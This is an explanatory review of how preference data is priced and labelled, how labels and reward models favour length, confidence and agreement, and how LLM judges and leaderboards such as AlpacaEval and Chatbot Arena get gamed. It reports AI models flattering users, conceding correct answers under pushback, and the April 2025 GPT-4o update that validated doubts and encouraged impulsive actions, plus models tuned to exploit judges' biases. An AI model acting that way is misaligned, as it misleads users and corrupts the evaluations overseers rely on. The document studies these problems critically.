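AlpacaFarm's 30 cents per pair is low compared with more recent estimates. Lambert puts a single human preference label at $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, compared with less than one cent for a label from GPT-4o. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites estimates of $0.50 to $1 for a human label and $0.001 to $0.01 for a model's. In the same paper, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. That works out to less than 0.02 cents per example, far less than either estimate for human labels.

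Simple judgements are cheaper. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech for $416, or about eight cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

Expert labels are expensive. If a specialist charges $150 an hour and takes ten minutes to check a pair of technical answers, the label costs $25. The extra expense can be worthwhile when models make poor judges. *MM-RLHF* (2025) used more than 50 annotators and eight experts to compare answers from models that handle images as well as text, and found that GPT-4o was significantly worse at this than human experts. GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, so developers would need to repeat the test with a current one before relying on the result.

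### What the same money buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and model annotators on the same budget, whereas most comparisons give both the same number of pairs to label. They estimated that human data cost $1.30 per example. Their synthetic examples cost about one cent each for helpful conversation and two cents for summaries. A budget of $1,000 therefore bought 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic conversations.

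Labelling accounted for nearly all the cost of the synthetic data. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote the conversations for about $16, and a larger model voted 32 times on which answer in each pair was better, for $1,053. On average, 92% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority. A single vote per pair would have cut the total cost by about 95% but made the labels somewhat noisier.

The researchers instruction-tuned three base models on the preferred answers and then trained them with DPO on the pairs. An LLM judge compared their outputs with reference answers. Most of the benefit of synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and more data added little or even did harm. Human data had hardly any effect on helpfulness at budgets up to $1,000. With $13,000, enough for 10,000 examples, it beat the best synthetic result on two of the three models, but it never caught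 up on summaries.

A small amount of human data could make a model worse. One of the base models, Qwen2.5 7B, had a win rate of 41% on summaries before training. The rate fell to 20% after training on 230 human examples, and it took about 6,000 examples, costing $7,800, to get back to 41%.

The synthetic and human examples contained different conversations and answers, so the study compares whole datasets and not just labels. An instruction-tuned model wrote all the synthetic answers, so the base models could learn its style before any preference label had an effect, which may explain much of the early gain. The judge was also a model, but it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

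The price of human data is uncertain too. Banerjee and colleagues based their estimate on what Anthropic had paid crowdworkers to hold whole conversations with a model while trying to provoke harmful answers, which takes longer than choosing between two finished answers. Their conclusions held at prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per example. At AlpacaFarm's price of 30 cents, the 10,000 examples would have cost $3,000 instead of $13,000, which is still several times what it cost for the synthetic data to reach its best results.

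Splitting the $13,000 between human and synthetic data didn't help. On summaries, Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 72% with the best synthetic dataset and 59% with the best human one, but only 52% to 56% with a mixture. The researchers mixed whole examples without choosing which ones people should label, so a more selective approach like RLTHF might still work.

The source of the human data also made a large difference. HelpSteer3, in which annotators compared assistants' answers under explicit guidelines, kept improving the models as the budget grew. SHP made all three models worse than before training. Its labels come from votes on Reddit comments, which people may upvote for being funny as readily as for being helpful.

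## Which behaviours do preference judgements reward?

Researchers have found that people's preference judgements tend to favour length, confidence and agreement with the user, and that training can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong tendency in the model. Each label records which answer somebody chose, but not why, so researchers can investigate what the labels reward by comparing the winning answers with the losing ones and checking who made the choices and what instructions they had.

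### Who judges, and by what instructions

To choose labellers for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive passages and rank model answers, then compared the results with their own choices. They also graded candidates' answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked for which topics and cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech. To pass, candidates needed roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and an average grade of about 6, so those who passed were likely to share the researchers' judgement on these matters. Of the 19 labellers who later answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

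The labellers also had detailed guidelines for the final evaluation, under which a good answer was not "overly long or rambling", did not assume that "football" meant the American game, and rejected false premises, such as the one in a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail. For borderline cases, labellers were told to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A developer building a tutor or an assistant for novelists would have chosen a different test.

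Guidelines for labellers can have unintended effects. InstructGPT's answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin listed factors such as the cannonball's density and described the outcome as hard to predict, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their instruction to reward "epistemic humility", which labellers applied even to questions with a fairly clear answer.

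When Anthropic collected the preference data it used before *Constitutional AI*, it largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for lighter checking. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For one dataset, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

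That variety was limited because roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers first reviewed it. The researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how well they wrote, expecting good writers to be good judges. When the researchers later compared their own labels with the workers' on about 320 examples, the labels matched only about 63% of the time.

The workers had been told that "lying isn't helpful", but they were not expected to check many facts, and they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The reward model trained on their choices had a similar weakness. One test item compared two replies about how American presidential elections work. The first admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The second gave a fluent explanation but said there were 270 electors in all; there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. The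 reward model strongly preferred the second reply. Its three most confident mistakes on the test were all of this kind, although people had written the test replies and the model had been trained only on machine-written ones.

InstructGPT hedged too much, while Anthropic's reward model scored admissions of ignorance too low. The two projects differed in too many ways to attribute this contrast to the labelling guidelines alone, but it is what one would expect if InstructGPT's labellers were told to reward humility and Anthropic's mostly followed their own intuition.

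### Longer answers

Preference training usually makes answers longer, as it did in AlpacaFarm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the rise in reward came from that. They grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared the average reward in each group before and after reinforcement learning with PPO. The share of the gain that length does not explain is

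$$\frac{\sum_b w_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{before}}\big)}{\bar r^{\text{after}} - \bar r^{\text{before}}}$$

where $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in length group $b$ and $w_b$ is the proportion of answers in that group. Suppose 100-token answers score 0.2 and 200-token answers 0.9, both before and after training. A model that moves from writing the first kind to writing the second gains 0.7 in reward, but no group has improved, so the share is zero.

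The researchers used three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to questions, and Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes. For RLCD, a model wrote both answers in each pair, and the preferred one came from the more favourable prompt. The researchers trained some models with ordinary PPO and others with a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. They also generated eight answers and kept the longest.

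| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The WebGPT figure of 2% is less precise than it looks, because few answers had similar lengths before and after training. When a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the answers shorter, 15% of the reward gain came from changes other than length, but the gain was much smaller. Longer answers accounted for most of the gain in both cases.

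A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preference data. Singhal and colleagues conclude that a higher win rate doesn't show that a reward model has learned much about good answers. The judges were AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which also tend to favour longer answers, but length alone can't explain their choices. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

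### Confidence mistaken for correctness

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group to check the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and details that contradicted the source text lowered it much less.

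The ratings might understate factual errors because raters don't mind them or don't notice them. To find out, the researchers varied the models' tone with hidden instructions, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. Crowdworkers looked for errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

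The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the normal tone, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew the purpose of the study when they checked the answers, but their checks are still more reliable than a quick reading.

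Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation alone doesn't establish which causes the other, since good answers may sound more assured. They also found that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. Because the models differed in other ways too, they call this preliminary evidence that preference training increases assertiveness.

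### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. More recent models have the same problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average when users stated a wrong answer as their belief.

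Sharma and colleagues tested whether preference data encourages sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being chosen, with the others held constant. The model correctly predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, but more truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

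The researchers also tested conflicts between truth and agreement, using 266 common misconceptions. In each test, a user states a misconception, and one reply corrects it while another persuasively agrees. The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred the agreeing reply to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. By itself, that result is weak evidence of sycophancy, because the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging a stranger's mistaken belief without internet access, so they probably chose agreeing replies more often because they found them convincing than because they felt flattered.

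Optimising for reward increased only some kinds of sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to flatter users' work in its feedback and to repeat their mistakes. But when the same reward model was used to pick the best of 32 replies from an earlier model, the selected replies were less likely to repeat users' mistakes. Sharma and colleagues attribute only part of the sycophancy to preference judgements, because some was already present before reinforcement learning.

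*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) rechecked Anthropic's data and two other datasets with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. A study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will therefore exaggerate how much preference judgements reward it.

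### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering users, the new version had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

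Before the launch, the model had done well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The company did not publish results from retraining the model without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the ratings caused. Thumbs-up ratings seem riskier than the choices of Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers, because the person giving the rating is often the person the model has just agreed with.

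### How training magnifies a slight preference

A small preference for agreement can cause a large change in a model's behaviour. Suppose that agreeing with the user makes a reply win 56% of comparisons against an equally good reply that does not. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement is then worth $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or about 0.24 reward points. If reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum of the usual objective, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, it multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by $e^{0.24/\beta}$, which is about 11 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A model that agreed 10% of the time would then agree about 55% of the time, even if the reward model had measured people's preference perfectly. Other rewarded features, including truthfulness, can offset this.

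Reward models can also learn a stronger preference than the one in the data. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, people or other label sources favoured the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward models' scores depended heavily on length:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
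| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy, data balanced by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation, data balanced by length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, mismatched pairs added | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Correlation, mismatched pairs added | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Tracking each training pair showed that the models learned little from most of them and stayed close to undecided. The pairs they did learn were mostly those in which people had preferred the longer answer, and their confident mistakes usually came from picking the longer answer. The preference for length was a weak but simple pattern, and it seems to have been easier to learn than whatever else guided people's choices.

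Preference data can be balanced so that longer answers win as often as shorter ones. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation between length and reward but left the reward model barely better than chance. It worked well on Stack, where the final model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before preference training, and the simulated judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model still favoured longer answers after balancing.

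Adding mismatched pairs reduced the correlation between reward and length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. These pairs label a rejected answer to the right question as better than a preferred answer to a different question, so the reward model has to score relevance. The final models' results were still mixed. Subtracting points for length during reinforcement learning worked less well, and on two of the datasets the reward did not rise.

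Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, extended this work to five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and reward models favoured the version that exaggerated it more than 60% of the time. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with human choices but +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Further training on pairs designed to counter these biases reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, without much reducing their scores on a general test of reward models.

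### Unclear instructions and weak pairs

These studies all concern the answers, but an unclear instruction can spoil a preference pair before anyone judges it. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) used a model to grade 1,500 UltraFeedback instructions for properties such as clarity, completeness and answerability. Llama 3 8B then answered each instruction several times. A reward model gave lower scores to both the best and the worst answers when the instruction was poor.

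A preference pair is a poor example to learn from when even the preferred answer is mediocre. A very bad rejected answer can also be a problem, because the model may soon have almost nothing left to learn from the comparison. In DPO, the weight of a pair in each training step is $\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did at the start of training. The weight starts at 0.5, when $u$ is 0, and falls to about 0.02 when $u$ reaches 4, which happens quickly for an easy pair.

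Lee and colleagues repaired instructions instead of discarding them. If either of two answers scored below a threshold, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote the instruction, and the model answered again, for up to three rounds. They did this for 32,000 instructions and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 18.8%, compared with 11.9% when trained on the original instructions. Paraphrasing the instructions gave 9.8%, and improving the answers instead gave 11.8%. Mistral 7B improved much less, from 13.0% to 14.6%.

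The same reward model chose which instructions needed work and labelled the final pairs, so "better" partly means "scored higher by that model". People judged that 88.4% of the rewritten instructions kept their original purpose. Repairing unclear requests also gives the model few examples of asking for clarification, which InstructGPT's guidelines described as helpful. Leaving such requests out, as InstructGPT's developers did with the worst ones, has the same drawback.

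Unclear instructions also make people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted disagreements in human-labelled preference data by cause and found that most came from causes such as underspecified tasks or different tastes in style, not labelling mistakes. If an instruction doesn't specify how much detail the user wants, two careful labellers can choose different answers and both be right.

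### Whose preferences count

Many disagreements between raters would remain even with perfectly clear instructions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recorded such disagreements among 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. The study gave participants no definition of a good answer, encouraged conversations about values and controversies, and linked each rating to a profile of the rater. Disagreement was common, but these subjects invite it, so PRISM can't show how often people disagree about everyday requests. Researchers can use the profiles to study who prefers what, which they can't do with a dataset that contains only anonymous labels.

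The mix of labellers can determine which answer wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of people in one country prefer answer A to answer B, but only 30% do in another. With equal numbers of labellers from each country, A wins 60% of comparisons. If four-fifths of the labellers come from the second country, A wins only 42%. Reward models trained on these two datasets would favour opposite answers even if each predicted its own labels as well as possible, and whichever model was used, people in both countries would get the same assistant.

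InstructGPT's reward models, when trained on four-fifths of the labellers, predicted the choices of the rest 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. This suggests that the models did not rely heavily on a few labellers' tastes. But all the labellers came through the same hiring process and followed the same guidelines. To save money, most comparisons had only one labeller each, so the data could not show where opinions were divided. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people an answer affects, for example when it concerns a minority group, or training models that can adapt to different groups.

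Recruiting more varied people captures their different preferences only if the answers they choose between also differ. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. If every answer to a question about caring for elderly parents assumes that personal independence matters most, somebody who puts family duty first cannot express that preference. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write sets of deliberately different answers and used them to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from the same five countries. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also used Community Alignment as one of its three datasets.

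### When is it a bias, and when a preference?

Length, warmth and confidence are not faults in themselves. Singhal and colleagues point out that a longer answer may be more informative. Somebody who asks for help planning a funeral probably wants a warm reply. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Many had missed its warmer manner. A developer who removes these features from the data entirely may be ignoring what people asked for.

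A rater's choice looks like a bias if they would change it after learning more about the answers, and like a preference if they would not. Researchers can test this by changing one feature of an answer while keeping the facts the same. Hosking and colleagues tried this with tone, but the cautious answers also made fewer claims, so they needed careful fact-checking to interpret the result. Unlike confidence, more complex language did go with fewer factual errors, so a rater who used complexity as a clue to accuracy would often have been right.

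Another test would be to give the same pairs to two groups and let only one look things up. Sharma and colleagues deliberately gave their crowdworkers no internet access. If people with access stopped choosing the persuasive falsehoods, the original choices would have been mistakes, and a developer could improve the labels by paying for more time and better tools. If the choices stayed the same, better tools wouldn't help.

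Some effects of a model's answers appear only after the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed personal conflicts with a model that either took their side or did not. People rated the sycophantic model's answers higher and were more willing to use it again, but they also became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Other studies cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* found that participants considered sycophantic models less biased, so asking users whether an answer flatters them may not reveal much.

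Making a model warmer can also make it less accurate in ways that a rater doesn't see. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer and found that their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as factual questions and medical advice. Users may want the warmth without the errors, but they can't express that by choosing between two whole answers. They could with separate ratings for tone and accuracy, provided somebody checks the facts.

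The participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments really did prefer the model that took their side, so more careful labelling would only have measured that preference more accurately. Developers can't tell from preference labels whether an assistant should satisfy that preference, because the answer depends on what they want the assistant to do for people.

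## What happens when an automatic evaluator becomes the target?

Researchers evaluated most of the datasets that followed Alpaca by how often an LLM judge preferred the answers of a model trained on them. If the judge tends to pick long answers, data that teaches a model to write long answers will look good even when the answers are no better. A public leaderboard makes this worse because it gives developers a reason to train for the score itself.

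### A judge that likes longer answers

Much of the team that built Alpaca released AlpacaEval in 2023. The model under test answers 805 instructions from several public collections, including Self-Instruct and OpenAssistant. For each instruction, an LLM judge compares the answer with a reference model's answer, in random order, and the average result is the win rate. The first version used text-davinci-003 as the reference and GPT-4 as the judge. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference and the judge, and the judge outputs a probability instead of picking a winner, so an answer preferred with 70% probability counts as 0.7 of a win. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, testing a model takes under three minutes and costs less than $10.

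The developers compared several possible judges with human choices on about 650 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, a single person 65.7%, and a rule that always picked the longer answer 62.2%. The developers also used each judge to rank nine models. GPT-4's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, while the length rule's had only 0.27. Nine models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but it is clear that an evaluator can agree with people on many single pairs and still rank models badly.

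When one answer was noticeably longer, GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time and people chose it 64%. AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for this at first because the two figures were so close. But the people were similar crowdworkers to those in AlpacaFarm, and the developers suspected that the preference for longer answers came partly from how they had collected the judgements. Once AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, models could gain a lot from GPT-4's preference for length, probably more than they could have with human readers.

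### Estimating the score at equal length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They started with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from three things, namely the model, the difference in length and the instruction. In simplified notation, the predicted probability that model $m$ wins on instruction $x$ is

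$$P_m(x) = \sigma\Big(a_m + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{s} + c_m\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's general advantage over the reference model, $\Delta_x$ is the length of its answer minus the length of the reference answer, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. $\tanh$ flattens large differences, so one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and three count as just under 1. The last term adjusts for how hard each instruction is for the reference model. The researchers estimated the difficulties $\gamma_x$ from all the models together and fitted the other three numbers for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

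In the second step, they set the length term to zero, left everything else as it was, and averaged the new predictions over the 805 instructions.

Suppose a model has $a_m = -0.6$ and $\phi_m = 0.8$, and the instruction term is 0.2. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer, the length term is $0.8 \times 0.76$, or 0.61. The sum is 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. If the answer is one standard deviation shorter, the sum is −1.01 and the chance is 27%. Setting the length term to zero makes the sum −0.4 and the chance 40% in both cases.

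To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told several models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model | Raw win rate: concise, normal, detailed | Corrected win rate: concise, normal, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2, 15.7, 24.4 | 18.2, 25.3, 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0, 2.6, 2.9 | 4.5, 5.9, 6.8 |

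Without the correction, one sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points. The correction reduced that change to about 10 points and almost eliminated the effect for Mixtral. Claude 2.1's score still varied by 12 points, down from 15.

The correction also reordered the leaderboard. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A Mistral model with preference training and best-of-16 sampling averaged 2,616 characters and fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues found that the largest falls were among open models with preference training, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited, deliberately or not, from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

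### How good is the correction?

Dubois and colleagues checked their ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on answers from two anonymous models. Over 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Their test of that improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence for it is only suggestive. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports only 0.908 over 20 leading models. It is much easier to rank GPT-4 above Alpaca than to put twenty strong models in order. LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, was introducing a competing benchmark, Arena-Hard, for which it reported 0.941.

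A more basic problem is that the regression does not show why longer answers win. If a model writes more when it has more to contribute, setting the length term to zero removes some credit for useful content as well as for padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information an answer contains. The correction is also less reliable for a model whose answers are nearly always longer than the reference answers, because the regression has few answer pairs of equal length to fit and the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the formula.

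Later the same year, researchers at Meta and New York University showed that the corrected score still depended on length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), they trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits and then varied the limits. The same model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, a difference that would be a respectable gain for a new dataset.

The researchers argue that many instructions don't determine how long the answer should be. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and where they will read the answer. The researchers therefore added a word limit to each AlpacaEval instruction and counted any longer answer as a loss. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time and won 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama 3 70B exceeded it 10% of the time and won 38.5%. On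 the ordinary length-corrected test, which uses the same questions without the word limits, GPT-4 Turbo had won 55.0% and Llama 3 70B 34.4%.

Length is only one weakness of such benchmarks, and people have raised their scores on them without giving useful answers.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several other known biases of LLM judges, including preferences based on an answer's position or sentiment and a preference for the judge's own writing. The last is the hardest to measure, because the judge's own answers may be better.

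Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same leaderboard. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%. Self-preference can explain only part of this difference, because Mistral Large also gave every other challenger, including GPT-3.5, a higher win rate than the other two judges did. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, and both Claude and Mistral ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

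Newer studies separate the two explanations more carefully. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with independent "gold" judgements of the same answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes checking whether a judge favours its own wrong answers more than equally wrong answers from a similarly capable model. Without that comparison, a judge that is only making mistakes on a hard question can look biased.

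Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, applied the same reasoning to whole model families. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers to 194 prompts, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers, only those of a relative. If $P(j,f)$ is the average share of wins that judge $j$ gives to family $f$, the extra support that a family gets from its own judge is

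$$\text{lift}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons under the Qwen judge and 54.4% under the other three judges, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's lift was also 7.6 points, from 42.1% to 49.7%. A simpler method, comparing a judge's win rate for its own family with its win rates for the others, would have given 16 points for Qwen and slightly less than zero for Yi. The results differ because the simpler method doesn't account for answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the best of the four while Yi's were the worst.

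Answers from models in the judge's own family received an average lift of 6.7 points, compared with a median gap of 1.09 points between adjacent models in AlpacaEval's top ten. Familiar wording may explain much of the lift, as judges assigned each token of these answers about twice the probability they assigned to a token from another family. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated lift by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues caution that this does not prove familiar wording is the cause.

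The order of the answers was an even larger problem. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the judge chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases, more often than the 50% expected from coin flips. They counted those cases as ties. The judges were fairly small open models from 2024, and stronger ones may be more consistent, but newer judges still favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's medical answers, and each ranked its own answer higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places.

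### One family as writer, filter and judge

*Preference Leakage* (2025) names a bias that arises when a judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family. In each case, the judge tends to favour models trained on that data.

Suppose two teacher models write equally useful datasets, and the judge belongs to the same model family as the first teacher. If the judge's bias towards its own family carries over to the student trained on the first dataset and adds seven points to its win rate, that student will win 57% of comparisons when it deserves 50%. With 805 instructions the standard error is under two points, so the result looks conclusive. The developer then adopts the first dataset and may use the same judge to filter the next one. Each round moves the data further towards what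 that model family already writes.

The actual effect of self-preference may be smaller. AlpacaEval's developers noticed that training on the judge's outputs did not seem to raise a model's win rate very much, and they considered self-preference a lesser problem than the judge's preference for longer answers. The effect also depends on which models are compared. OpenAI's models wrote AlpaGasus's training data, filtered it and judged the results, but its main opponent, Alpaca, was trained on data from the same teacher, so a preference for OpenAI's prose would have helped both models. When GPT-4 compared Peng and colleagues' model with Alpaca, only Peng and colleagues' model had been trained on GPT-4's outputs, so self-preference could have favored it.

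Using a judge from an unrelated family is an easy check. A panel of several judges is better, though the results still depend on which judges are chosen. In Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of the outcomes. Human evaluators with no connection to the data offer a more independent check, but they have their own preferences.

### Voters as the target

Chatbot Arena has more human judges than any laboratory could easily pay for. Visitors can ask anything they like and vote on the answers. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to their votes and reports scores on a scale where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

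Chatbot Arena voters also respond to length and layout. In August 2024, the operators added *style control*, which resembles AlpacaEval's correction. The regression that produces the scores now includes differences in answer length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, so the ranking can leave out their estimated effect. It shares the weakness of AlpacaEval's correction, because it adjusts for a list in the same way whether the list is decoration or the clearest way to answer.

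In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place Arena score. The score belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. LMArena, the organisation that now runs the site, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The downloadable version later appeared in 32nd place, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

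heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its headline, that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. Whatever one thinks of Meta's conduct, the customised version pleased voters, and its rank was a poor guide to the model that developers actually received.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the reply

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. The site let companies do this and publish only the score they liked. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

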